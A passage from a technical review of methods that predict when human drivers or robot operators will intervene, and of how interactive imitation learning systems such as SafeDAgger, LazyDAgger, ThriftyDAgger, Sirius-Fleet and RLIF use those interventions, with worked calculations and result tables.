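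The group developed this system over several papers. *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2020) used only the car's motion and the number of objects it had detected, recorded over three months of test drives. Its accuracy was over 80% up to seven seconds ahead. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2021) added the car's planned paths and used data on more than 2,600 disengagements from six months of driving. In *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022), Kuhn and three colleagues combined motion with camera images and reported an accuracy above 85% seven seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 20%. Using motion, planned paths and camera images together, Kuhn predicted over 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate below 15%.

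These systems predict disengagements of any kind, including those the supervisor didn't choose. According to TUM's *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, the recordings include cases where the car asked the driver to intervene and cases where the driver chose to. A predictor could do well on the first kind by learning when the car's fault detection triggers. The share of each kind in the BMW data is unclear. In one set of test reports from other companies, drivers started 80% of disengagements, according to a study cited in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

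A false-alarm rate of 15% may be too high for ordinary driving, because the test data probably contained far more disengagements than ordinary driving does, as in the Tesla study by Fridman and colleagues. TUM reports about 2,500 disengagements in total, and the ten seconds before each add up to about seven hours. That is half of the 14 hours of driving in the paper, which suggests that the data was split equally between the lead-up to disengagements and normal driving.

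The next table applies Kuhn's figures, 86% detection and 15% false alarms, to an hour of driving in which the predictor makes one decision every ten seconds.

| Disengagements per hour | Predicted | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12.9 | 52 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.86 | 54 | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.086 | 54 | 0.2% |

The first row is close to the rate in the Tesla data. The other rows represent better cars, where a driver would hear almost one false alarm a minute and soon ignore every alarm. Such a predictor would still be useful for tasks that don't disturb anyone, such as choosing which recordings engineers should review.

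### Labels that don't need a disengagement

Disengagements are scarce, so some researchers have looked for a substitute. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained a network on human driving to predict the driver's steering and speed. They counted a failure whenever the network's prediction differed too much from what the driver did. They trained a second network to predict whether a failure would occur within the next two seconds. This method labels every moment of ordinary driving without requiring anyone to supervise an unreliable car.

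The researchers split their roughly 150,000 driving sequences into three equal parts, one to train the driving network, one to train the failure predictor and one for testing. A network makes fewer mistakes on the data it was trained on, so a failure predictor trained on the driving network's data would have seen too few failures.

Hecker and colleagues report a safety gain rather than detection and false-alarm rates. The gain measures how much safety improves when a human drives during the moments with the highest predicted risk, compared with a baseline that hands over the same amount of driving at regular intervals. They don't define the gain precisely, but the numbers make sense if it compares how many failures remain under each method. On that reading, if a human does a share m of the driving and the gain is g, the predictor catches 1 − (1 − m)/(1 + g) of the failures, while the baseline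 would catch about m.

| Share of time the human drives | Gain, strict definition | Failures caught | Gain, loose definition | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9% | 16% | 52.5% | 41% |
| 25% | 19.0% | 37% | 153.7% | 70% |
| 40% | 34.9% | 56% | 349.9% | 87% |

The strict definition counts a difference of 5° in steering wheel angle or 2 km/h in speed as a failure, while the loose definition requires 10° or 5 km/h. Small differences are harder to predict, possibly because they are partly noise in the recordings.

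The weakness of this approach is that the driving network can differ from the human driver without making a mistake. The network failed most often at junctions, partly because it had no information about where the driver wanted to go. If the human turned left and the network would have gone straight, that counted as a failure even if both choices were safe. The predictor therefore partly learned to recognize places where drivers have a choice of route. The network also never controlled the car, so the data contain none of the situations its errors would have caused.

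Fridman and colleagues instead compared two automated systems, Tesla's Autopilot and their own steering network. Their software limits both steering angles to 10° in either direction, rescales them to between −1 and 1, and adds up the differences between them over 30 video frames, or one second. It flags any total above 10, an average disagreement of about 3.3°. This threshold gave the best result on the 6,500 disengagements, where the false-alarm rate and the rate of missed disengagements averaged 9.6%.

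Comparing outputs works for a system whose inner workings are secret, but it fails if both systems make the same mistake. In a test from the same paper, two image classifiers disagreed on 23.3% of photographs. If a person had corrected every disagreement, the better classifier's error rate would have fallen from 25.2% to 10.7%, compared with 19.3% if the person had checked the same number of random photographs. But over 40% of the original errors would have remained, because both classifiers had given the same wrong answer. Likewise, two steering systems that follow the same misleading lane marking will leave the road without disagreeing.

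The next table compares the three approaches.

| What counts as trouble | Warning time | Share caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recorded disengagement (Kuhn) | 7 seconds | Over 86% | Under 15% |
| A difference from human driving (Hecker and colleagues) | Up to 2 seconds | About 70%, with 25% human driving and the loose definition | Not reported |
| Disagreement between two systems (Fridman and colleagues) | Up to 5 seconds | About 90% | About 10% |

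The percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the researchers tested them on different cars, roads and kinds of trouble. Kuhn points out that the Tesla system was for highways only, whereas the BMW cars also drove in cities. The warning times also measure different things. Kuhn's figure is for predictions made seven seconds before a disengagement. Fridman and colleagues' figure is the earliest that a prediction could count as correct, and some of their correct predictions would have come too late to help.

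Recorded disengagements are probably the best of the three labels for preventing harm, because they come from real cars in real situations. But they become scarcer as cars improve, so developers may need the other two labels to find problems that no driver has yet reacted to.

### Recent work on takeovers

The 2026 takeover model of Wang and Zhou looks only a quarter of a second ahead. In principle, its probabilities can be combined into a longer forecast, where h is the probability of a disengagement in one such interval if there hasn't been one yet:

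P(disengagement within n intervals) = 1 − (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_n).

If h were 2% in each of the 12 quarter-second intervals in three seconds, the probability of a takeover within those three seconds would be about 22%. But each h depends on the speeds and distances at the start of its interval, so a real three-second forecast would also have to predict how both vehicles will move. A quarter-second forecast is enough for studying what makes drivers take over, but it leaves too little time for a warning.

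Other researchers use disengagements to improve the car. In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from 2,843 robotaxi disengagements in Beijing and Guangzhou. They argue that the cause of a takeover often occurs some time before it, and that some takeovers aren't caused by the car's driving. Their system therefore looks for a cause before it retrains the driving policy.

The system assumes that policies fail when other road users do something unfamiliar. A network trained on the policy's own driving history predicts where each nearby vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian could be one second later. The system samples 1,000 such positions and calculates how probable the actual position was. A movement with a probability below 0.01% counts as unfamiliar. The system treats the part of the recording from the first unfamiliar movement to the takeover as the reason for the disengagement. If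 there is no unfamiliar movement, it classes the disengagement as casual and ignores it.

Next, the system rebuilds the scene in a simulator to retrain the policy. In some runs, the pedestrian or vehicle repeats the surprising move before it starts reacting to the car. In others, it starts reacting earlier and may never make that move. This variety keeps the policy from memorizing a single recording.

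The researchers reconstructed 100 cases in which a pedestrian or cyclist rushed across the road and 100 in which an overtaking vehicle cut in. They trained on fewer than 5% of these cases. The table shows how often the retrained policies collided or got stuck. All other runs were successful.

| Training method | Rushed crossing: collided | Rushed crossing: stuck | Cut-in: collided | Cut-in: stuck |
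|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recording | 45% | 0% | 42% | 0% |
| Reason starts at a random moment | 12% | 39% | 35% | 15% |
| Reason starts where DRARL finds it | 0% | 18% | 6% | 13% |

DRARL needs very little data to prevent most collisions. Zhou and colleagues also say that it keeps the car from becoming too cautious, but this is true only in comparison with the random start. The car never got stuck with simple replay, whereas with DRARL it failed to get through in some cases where it would otherwise have collided. That is preferable in these scenes, but it would be a serious problem if the car also got stuck in ordinary traffic.

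When the researchers assumed that the reason for a takeover began at the moment of the takeover, retraining brought almost no improvement, because the mistake had already happened by then. Moving the start as far back as possible wasn't best either. A fixed window before each stop, like the one Fridman and colleagues used, therefore captures its cause only roughly.

The evidence that DRARL recognizes casual takeovers is weaker. DRARL correctly found no reason for a takeover in 92.5% of 2,400 test frames, or 99.7% when limited to objects within 20 m. But these frames came from normal driving, and the researchers assumed that a driver had taken over in each. Real casual takeovers may happen in busier or stranger scenes. The method can also discard justified takeovers. If a policy habitually passes parked cars too closely, nothing in the scene is unfamiliar when the driver intervenes, so the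 method will classify the takeover as casual.

### Whether the driver is ready

Predicting whether a driver will take over differs from predicting whether they could do it well if asked. Researchers usually study this second ability, called *readiness*, by having the car request a takeover at a chosen moment. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), for example, covers 513 takeovers, recorded from 30 seconds before the request until the driver has completed a lane change. Its measures include reaction time and takeover quality. Because the car starts each takeover, these data contain little information about when drivers would step in by themselves.

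A network called DeepTake predicts takeover intention, timing and quality with accuracies of 83–96%. These figures can't be compared with Kuhn's, because *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) groups DeepTake with models of what drivers do after a handover. The paper also warns that such models are least reliable in the first three seconds after the handover, when the driver's state of mind is changing quickly and the training data may contain nothing similar.

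A useful warning depends on both predictions. Seven seconds may be enough for a driver who is watching the road, but in research cited by Wang and Zhou, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over in non-urgent situations, and Kuhn cites studies in which regaining control took up to 40 seconds. Braking then takes time to work. In the takeovers with braking that Wang and Zhou recorded, the average time to collision kept falling until about 1.2 seconds after the assistance disengaged. If trouble is predicted in seven seconds and the driver needs ten, the car should slow down by itself.

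Combining the two predictions carelessly can make a warning system worse. Suppose developers add a camera that tracks the driver's eyes and use its data to predict takeovers. Distracted drivers take over less often, so the predictor will learn to give a lower probability when the driver is looking at a phone. That may be accurate, but a system that warns only when the probability is high would then give no warning when the driver most needs one. Developers can avoid this by predicting what an attentive driver would do and using the eye data only to decide how early to warn.

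## Using predictions to decide when to call the supervisor

A stop predictor outputs a probability, and a robot-gated system needs a rule that turns this probability into a decision to call someone. Suppose a call takes 20 seconds of the supervisor's time and a missed stop leads to 30 minutes of repair work. If the supervisor would need to step in with probability p, then staying silent costs p × 30 minutes on average, while calling costs 20 seconds. The robot should therefore call when

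p × (cost of a missed stop) > cost of a call,

which here means p > 20 / 1,800, or about 1.1%. At exactly this threshold, the supervisor answers 90 calls to prevent one repair, and 90 calls of 20 seconds take the same 30 minutes.

This calculation requires a calibrated probability. A predictor trained on balanced data gives inflated scores, so a robot that applied the 1.1% threshold to them would call the supervisor far too often.

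The rule also assumes that every missed stop wastes the same amount of time. But supervisors often step in out of preference, as drivers did more than half the time in the study by Schwager and colleagues. If half of the missed stops waste no time, the average loss falls to 15 minutes and the threshold rises to 2.2%.

The threshold also depends on how often a call prevents the repair. If it does so only 80% of the time, the threshold rises to 1.4%. A low threshold may make calls less effective, because a supervisor who finds nothing wrong in 89 calls out of 90 will probably look less carefully at the next one.

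Lastly, the rule assumes the robot has only one chance to decide whether to call, although it can often wait a moment and check again. The decision then depends on the chance of damage before the supervisor could answer a later call. A robot arm holding a cup above a table can usually wait, but a car at 50 km/h may not be able to, because it travels almost 280 m in the 20 seconds a call takes.

The costs are hard to know in advance, and the systems below set their thresholds in other ways.

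### One threshold for calling, another for handing back

*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) builds on SafeDAgger, an earlier method with a single fixed threshold. In SafeDAgger, a classifier estimates whether the robot's action would differ from the supervisor's by more than a set amount. The supervisor takes over when the classifier's output reaches 0.5, and the robot regains control when the output falls below 0.5. The classifier learns from the supervisor's actions, so it doesn't need records of when anyone chose to step in.

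With a single threshold, control can switch back and forth. The supervisor moves the robot slightly, the classifier's output drops to 0.49, the robot resumes, and two steps later it calls again. LazyDAgger has a second, stricter threshold for returning control to the robot. Once the supervisor is in control, the system can compare their action with the one the robot would have taken, so it no longer needs the classifier's estimate. For example, it might call the supervisor when it predicts that their headings will differ by more than 8°, but return control only when the actual difference is below 2°.

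Hoque and colleagues measure the benefit with a version of the burden formula from the first section:

B = L × C + D,

where C counts switches in both directions, L is the time lost in each switch, and D is the number of actions the supervisor takes. Ten interventions of two actions each cost 20L + 20, while two interventions of ten actions each cost 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as ten actions, that is 220 against 60 for the same amount of actual help.

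They tested both methods on a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric. A person gave corrections by clicking on an image. The figures are totals over ten trials.

| Method | Successful trials | Switches | Supervisor actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 |

LazyDAgger needed 60% fewer switches but 26% more supervisor actions. If a switch takes as long as one action, the total burden falls by 26%, from 87 to 64. If it takes as long as ten actions, the burden falls by 55%. LazyDAgger is less work whenever L, the time a switch takes measured in actions, is above 0.28, which is almost certainly true for this task. In simulations of three walking and running robots, the break-even values of L were 0, 4.3 and 7.6, so whether LazyDAgger saves work there depends more on how long a switch takes. The supervisor in those simulations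 was a trained program, and the study did not measure L for a person.

Both of LazyDAgger's failures with the fabric happened because the system didn't call the supervisor when the robot's action was far from what the supervisor would have done. A better rule for handing control back to the robot would not have prevented either failure.

### A budget of calls

ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues published later in 2021, sets its thresholds according to how much help a supervisor can give. The developer chooses a budget, such as calls at 1% of steps, and the system sets a risk threshold that only the riskiest 1% of the situations the robot has visited so far exceed. It sets a second threshold in the same way for *novelty*, measured by how much five policies trained on different samples of the demonstrations disagree. The system calls the supervisor when a situation exceeds either threshold.

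Because novelty and risk can each trigger a call, the total number of calls can be almost twice the budget. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to place a ring over a peg, the budget was 1% of steps, but novelty triggered calls at 1.15% of steps and risk at another 0.79%.

A budget also doesn't account for how much repair time each call saves. With the times from the earlier example, a call at a risk of 0.2% takes 20 seconds and saves less than 4 seconds of repair on average. If the riskiest 1% of situations all have a risk above 10%, the robot won't call in others where a 20-second call would save minutes on average. A budget makes more sense when the supervisor's time is fixed, such as on a night shift with one person on duty.

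Limiting the number of calls doesn't necessarily limit the supervisor's work. The next table covers 10,000 steps of training on the ring task and leaves out the demonstrations that every method started with. HG-DAgger is the human-gated method of Kelly and colleagues.

| Method | Interventions | Steps under human control | Success without help afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24% |
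| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger called the supervisor about as often as LazyDAgger, but the supervisor controlled the robot for four times as many steps, 42% of the total. Each intervention is long because ThriftyDAgger keeps the supervisor in control until the estimated risk falls below the median. The robot learned the task best this way, but it also had far more human actions to learn from, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from calling at the right moments.

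### Thresholds that change with feedback

A threshold chosen at the start can become wrong when the robot, the task or the supervisor changes. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, update the robot's uncertainty while it works. Their system, ConformalDAgger, puts an interval around each action the robot proposes. Whenever the supervisor provides the action they would have taken, the system adjusts the interval's half-width q:

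q_{t+1} = q_t + (γ / f_t) × (err_t − α).

Here err_t is 1 if the supervisor's action lies outside the interval (a miss) and 0 otherwise (a hit), α is the share of misses the developer accepts, γ sets the size of the adjustments, and f_t is the probability of getting feedback at that step. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 1 cm and the supervisor gives feedback at every step. Each miss then widens the interval by 0.9 cm on each side, and each hit narrows it by 0.1 cm on each side. These changes balance when there is one miss for every nine hits, which is the 10% miss rate the developer accepts. If feedback arrives at one step in ten, each adjustment is ten times as large to make up for the steps without feedback.

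The method is mathematically guaranteed to bring the share of misses close to α in the long run, whatever situations the robot meets, but the guarantee is loose for short runs. In the example with constant feedback, if the robot's action can be at most 10 cm from the supervisor's, the share of misses can still differ from 10% by up to 11/T after T steps, which is 11 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.1 after 1,000. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real runs are finite.

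The guarantee also doesn't cover missed stops. ConformalDAgger calls the supervisor when its uncertainty exceeds a separate threshold that the developer chooses. The 10% of actions outside the interval could include every dangerous one, and the robot might not call for any of them. The system also needs some feedback when it hasn't called, because otherwise it couldn't detect errors it makes when its uncertainty is low. Zhao and colleagues assume that the supervisor sometimes steps in unprompted, so someone must be watching at least part of the time.

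ConformalDAgger is most useful when the supervisor's standards change. In one test, a robot arm had learned to wipe away a line by moving a sponge straight along it, and the supervisor then switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger's intervals widened, so the robot called more often than it did with a method based on disagreement between policies. The extra calls helped it learn the new movement faster.

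*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) criticizes uncertainty more broadly as a reason to call the supervisor. In a driving simulator, the moments when the policy was uncertain didn't match those when a human-gated supervisor would step in, and a fixed threshold didn't adapt as the policy improved. The paper's Adaptive Intervention Mechanism therefore learns when to call by imitating the human's decisions to intervene. This is much closer to a stop predictor than the other methods discussed so far. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger predict differences between actions, ThriftyDAgger estimates novelty and the risk of failure, and ConformalDAgger tracks errors in the robot's actions.

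### Learning from interventions when to call

The most detailed evidence on calling rules that learn from real stops comes from three studies by one group in Texas. The first, *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022), describes a human-gated system called Sirius, in which an operator constantly watched a robot arm and took over when it made a mistake. The operator took about two seconds to react, or 15 robot actions, so the researchers treated the 15 steps before each takeover as probable mistakes. Over three rounds of work and retraining, the share of steps under human control fell, but the operator still had to watch every step. Liu and colleagues call their measure of workload simplistic.

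Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, trained a predictor on the steps before each takeover so that the operator could look away. They combined it with a learned model in which one network condenses the camera images and the arm's position into a list of numbers, and another predicts how those numbers will change after each action. The system alternates between this model and the robot's policy to simulate 200 possible futures, each ten steps long.

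A classifier then sorts the imagined situations into three groups: normal operation, the moments before a human takeover, and human control. Human control has its own group because people often make corrections in the same places where the robot makes mistakes, and the classifier was more accurate when it could tell corrections from mistakes. The system calls the supervisor if the average failure score is above 0.6 in at least five of the last ten steps, or if the imagined situations are too unlike the original demonstrations. The researchers balanced the training data, so the 0.6 is not a probability and can't be compared with the 1.1% in the cost rule.

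When called, the operator watches the robot and decides whether to take over. A false alarm therefore doesn't interrupt the robot, and each decision provides a new label for the classifier. But a ten-step warning lasts only 1.3 seconds at the speed of the original Sirius robot. Liu and colleagues tested only slow tasks in which mistakes are easy to correct. In faster tasks, someone in another room would probably arrive too late.

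They compared the system with ThriftyDAgger and with MoMaRT and PATO, two methods that call the operator when a situation is unfamiliar or uncertain. The table shows how often the robot and operator together succeeded in the third round. The first two tasks were simulated, and the others used a real robot arm.

| Task | Runtime monitoring | ThriftyDAgger | PATO | MoMaRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a nut on a peg | 100% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 70.0% |
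| Threading | 98.7% | 77.5% | 78.1% | 80.0% |
| Packing a coffee pod | 92.5% | 57.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Assembling gears | 82.9% | 70.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

The researchers kept the number of interventions about the same for every method, so the higher success rates suggest that this system called the supervisor at better moments, but don't show that it needed less help. ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate tended to fall as a task progressed, so a fixed threshold caused false alarms early and missed problems late. The policies ThriftyDAgger compares also disagreed at moments when several actions were reasonable, such as gripping or releasing an object.

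Runtime monitoring had an advantage that the table doesn't show, because an operator watched its entire first round to produce the labels. That work is worthwhile only if the robot then operates long enough with less supervision.

Letting the operator look away also led to more failures. In the original Sirius study, which included similar coffee and gear tasks, the robot and a constantly watching operator always succeeded. With runtime monitoring, about one gear run in six failed. Suppose a run takes one minute and a failure takes 30 minutes to repair. Repairs then average about five minutes per run, so having someone watch constantly would take less time overall. If a failure takes only a minute to reset, resets average about ten seconds per run, and relying on the monitor to call the operator is probably the better choice.

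### How well the calls match a person's stops

Liu and colleagues also had an operator watch every step of some runs, then checked whether the predictor marked the same steps as the operator. They divided the number of steps that both had marked by the number that at least one had marked. For example, if the operator and the predictor each mark 20 steps and nine are the same, the result is 9/31, or 0.29.

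Across the four tasks, runtime monitoring scored between 0.21 and 0.32, and ThriftyDAgger between 0.04 and 0.20. If these scores cover all steps together, they correspond to an F1 of 0.34 to 0.48 for runtime monitoring and 0.08 to 0.33 for ThriftyDAgger. Learning from real stops helped, but the predictor and the operator still disagreed about most of the steps that either one marked.

Only one operator supervised each task, so the predictor may have learned that operator's habits as well as signs of trouble. The robot may have succeeded so often despite the weak match because the operator was present after a call. A call several seconds too early still works if the operator keeps watching until the mistake happens.

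### Sirius-Fleet and many tasks at once

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to robots that do many tasks. Its system, Sirius-Fleet, trains one shared model of the future on videos of many tasks, because training a separate model for each task would take too much data. The researchers then train a small failure classifier for each task on the steps before human takeovers. After each round, they retrain these classifiers on the latest interventions, which reflect what operators now consider risky.

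The system also calls when a predicted situation is too far from the familiar ones, and this threshold depends on how much help the task has needed. The researchers describe it as looser for tasks the robot does well and stricter for those it does badly. They set it at a percentile θ of the distances measured in earlier data:

θ = 95.2 − 17.7 × e^(−3.2r).

This matches the paper's description if r is the share of steps the robot did by itself. The paper's text instead uses the share under human control, which would make the system call the supervisor more often as the robot improved. With r as the robot's own share, θ is 91.6 when the robot does half the steps and 94.5 when it does all of them. Calls for novelty would therefore become rarer as the robot improved, but even a robot that never needed help would flag about 5.5% of situations like those in the earlier data, unless averaging over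 the predicted futures removed some of them.

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius-Fleet with five human operators on 12 kinds of simulated kitchen task and 10 tasks with a real robot arm. As before, people watched the whole first round. Over three rounds, the robots and operators together succeeded more than 95% of the time. The robots' success without help rose by 13% in simulation and 45% on the real arm.

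Liu and colleagues also compared Sirius-Fleet with ThriftyDAgger, PATO and MoMaRT on five of the simulated tasks, with all four set to the same rate of intervention. Sirius-Fleet had the highest combined success rate. The other methods needed a separate model for each task, and most used fixed thresholds that triggered calls to the supervisor too often on some tasks and too rarely on others.

The researchers also tested the two reasons for calling separately. The percentages show how well the calls overlapped with an operator's interventions.

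| Task | Unfamiliar situations only | Failure classifier only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up a coffee mug | 85.1% | 87.0% | 99.4% |
| Moving an object from counter to cabinet | 43.1% | 56.2% | 73.7% |
| Turning off a microwave | 54.9% | 50.0% | 74.5% |
| Turning off a tap | 11.3% | 38.8% | 45.0% |
| Opening a double door | 42.8% | 63.3% | 78.4% |

The classifier that learned from human stops did better than the novelty check on four of the five tasks. This supports the criticism that uncertainty alone is a poor predictor of when people step in. Adding the novelty check to the classifier still helps, perhaps because a classifier can't detect kinds of trouble that no operator has yet stopped. But if the measure counts only the human interventions the system caught, combining two triggers would improve the score even if most of the extra calls were false alarms.

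### What return on human effort measures

The success rate of a robot and operator together can be high simply because the operator does most of the work. Both studies therefore also report the *return on human effort*, the task performance obtained per unit of human intervention. They use a normalized version:

return = success rate / (1 + H/T),

where H is the number of human interventions and T the total number of time steps. The next table uses invented figures and counts every step under human control as one intervention.

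| Situation | Success rate | H/T | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person does everything | 100% | 1 | 0.50 |
| The robot gets no help | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| The person does 20% of steps | 95% | 0.2 | 0.79 |
| The person does 10% of steps | 95% | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| The person does 10% of steps | 87% | 0.1 | 0.79 |

The formula gives human effort little weight. Halving the person's share from 20% to 10% raises the return by only 9%, and a fall in the success rate from 95% to 87% cancels that gain. If H counts each takeover once, however long it lasts, effort barely changes the return. With one takeover in a run of 200 steps, the return is then 99.5% of the success rate.

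A rising return can therefore mean that the robot succeeds more often, that people help less, or both. Success rates rose between the second and third rounds of the 2023 study, so much of the increase in return probably came from success. Sirius-Fleet's combined success was already high, so its rising return is better evidence that people had to do less. The formula doesn't include the time people spend watching, which is the labour these systems are supposed to save.

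### Whether fewer calls mean less work

A supervisor answers calls, works out the situation after each one, watches the robot, and controls it. Suppose a robot calls 40 times in an hour, and each time the supervisor spends 30 seconds working out what is happening, 45 seconds watching, and 15 seconds controlling the robot. The supervisor is busy for the whole hour, but a study that records only human control would report ten minutes of work.

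The ThriftyDAgger paper has the best measurements of this kind. Ten people each looked after three simulated robots doing the ring task. With the robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch all three robots and couldn't play. The table shows averages per session.

| Method | Interventions | Time in control | Session length | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
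|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 533 s | 793 s | 5.1 | No game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 448 s | 613 s | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 415 s | 610 s | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 365 s | 626 s | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Fewer calls reduced people's work, but by less than the drop in calls. LazyDAgger interrupted people less than half as often as SafeDAgger, yet they spent only 7% less time controlling robots. ThriftyDAgger did best on every measure of work, and its robots completed the most tasks. Even with ThriftyDAgger, people were controlling a robot for 58% of the session. At about two minutes per robot, five robots would have kept them busy the whole time.

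The card game shows roughly how much interruptions slow people down. Per minute of free time, people found 6.4 pairs with SafeDAgger, 6.5 with LazyDAgger and 7.6 with ThriftyDAgger. LazyDAgger interrupted people half as often as SafeDAgger, but they played at almost the same speed. People found more pairs in total with ThriftyDAgger mostly because they had more free time. Results varied widely between participants, so a small slowdown from switching tasks could easily have gone unnoticed.

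People disliked being interrupted. They rated SafeDAgger as more frustrating and mentally demanding than LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, and complained that the robots kept calling them in nearly identical situations. They gave HG-DAgger similarly poor ratings, apparently because keeping track of three robots at once was tiring.

The study probably understates how long people need to understand the situation when they take over. They took about 1.9 seconds per action with both SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, although SafeDAgger made them take over more than twice as often. But the task was always the same, the controls were on the same computer, and the simulated robot waited for the first key press, which a moving car can't do.

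The other studies measured less of the work.

| Study | Interventions | Time in control | Time watching | Time to regain the situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LazyDAgger | Counted | Number of actions | Not measured | Left as an unknown, L |
| ThriftyDAgger, with ten people | Counted | Actions and seconds | Only as session length for HG-DAgger | Not measured separately |
| Sirius | Not the main measure | Share of steps | Constant | Reaction time while already watching |
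| Runtime monitoring | Kept about equal between methods | Not reported separately | Not reported | Not reported |
| Sirius-Fleet | Not reported separately | Share of steps | Not reported | Not reported |

The omission of time spent watching matters most for runtime monitoring and Sirius-Fleet, because they call a person to watch rather than to take over. If most calls end without an intervention, watching could be the largest part of the operator's work.

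## Training the agent on its own stops

Researchers also use intervention logs to improve the policy, since a robot that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer interventions. LaND, the sidewalk planner, used a stop predictor to rate plans while the robot drove. The methods below instead retrain the agent so that it no longer proposes actions that made a supervisor step in.

Each method must assume something about what a stop means, and the choice of assumption matters most when the supervisor is slow or clumsy. In this invented log, a sidewalk robot turns towards a driveway by mistake at step 2 and is already steering back at step 3. The supervisor takes over only at step 4 and steers too sharply, towards a hedge.

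| Step | Situation | Robot's action | Person's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear sidewalk | Straight on | None |
| 2 | Driveway opening on the right | 15° right | None |
| 3 | Driveway fills half the view | 10° left | None |
| 4 | Driveway still close | 10° left (proposed) | 40° left |

### Bad steps and good enough steps

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, assume that a supervisor accepts any action that is good enough and takes over as soon as one isn't. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), labels the last few steps before a takeover as bad and the earlier ones as good enough. A model estimates the cost of each action, and the agent takes the cheapest one. The training loss depends on the kind of step, with B as a fixed threshold:

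| Kind of step | Loss |
|---|---|
| Good enough | max(0, cost(s, a) − B) |
| Bad | max(0, B − cost(s, a)) |
| Correction a_h | λ × Σ max(0, cost(s, a_h) − cost(s, a′)), summed over all other actions a′ |

If B is 0 and the model gives the turn towards the driveway a cost of −0.3, the loss is 0.3 because the turn is a bad step. Training then raises the cost. A good enough step with the same cost has no loss, so the model doesn't need to rank acceptable actions against each other. A correction must have a lower cost than every alternative, and λ sets the weight of this requirement.

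Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn without hitting anything. They labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. HG-DAgger, which learns only from corrections, needed less human control before it stopped colliding (223 steps against 311), but its car weaved from side to side, and its steering was about 60% jerkier than EIL's. A car trained only on recoveries learns to swerve away from a wall, but not to keep clear of it. Spencer and colleagues also prove that a policy can copy recoveries almost perfectly and still do arbitrarily badly at avoiding the next takeover. The experiment covered only one corner, so it is weak evidence about which method learns faster in general.

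### A stop as a penalty

RLIF, the method of Luo and colleagues, doesn't need the person to demonstrate anything well. It gives the agent this reward:

r = −1 for the step just before an intervention, and 0 for every other step.

Reinforcement learning then also penalizes earlier actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot's steering at step 3 gets the full −1, and the mistake at step 2 gets −0.99. The robot can't tell from one run which of the two caused the stop, but it can after many runs if steering back usually brings no penalty. The person's own action gets 0 unless it leads to another stop.

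Luo and colleagues used simulated supervisors for a two-legged walking robot to test how much the supervisor's skill matters. Scores in the table are scaled so that a strong expert gets 100.

| Supervisor's own score | RLIF | RLIF, stops at random moments | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| About 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 |
| About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |

RLIF still produced an excellent walker with a poor supervisor, but only if the stops came at the right moments. Random stops worked almost as well when the supervisor was skilled, probably because the skilled actions in the log were enough to learn from. HG-DAgger also reached 113 when the most skilled supervisor stepped in very often at random times.

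The timing of the stops came from a separate value estimate, and when Luo and colleagues made that estimate worse, the resulting policies got worse too. Their analysis also limits how far the agent's total reward can fall short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ (shortfall of the supervisor's better policy) + δε / (1 − γ).

The first term uses the better of the supervisor's two policies, one for acting and one for judging. δ is the tolerated margin of error, ε is how often the agent would act differently from the supervisor, and γ is the discount factor. For ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 20δ, so errors too small to trigger a stop can add up to 20 times the tolerated margin.

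RLIF learned to insert a peg with a real robot arm in 20 minutes under a person's supervision, reaching a 100% success rate. In a later comparison by Teegavarapu and colleagues, it failed to learn two simulated tasks, one within 8,000 steps and the other within 12,000.

A fixed penalty is also unfair to an agent that is already recovering when the person reacts. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, therefore base the penalty on how much the two actions differ:

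penalty = 1 − cos(angle between the agent's action and the person's).

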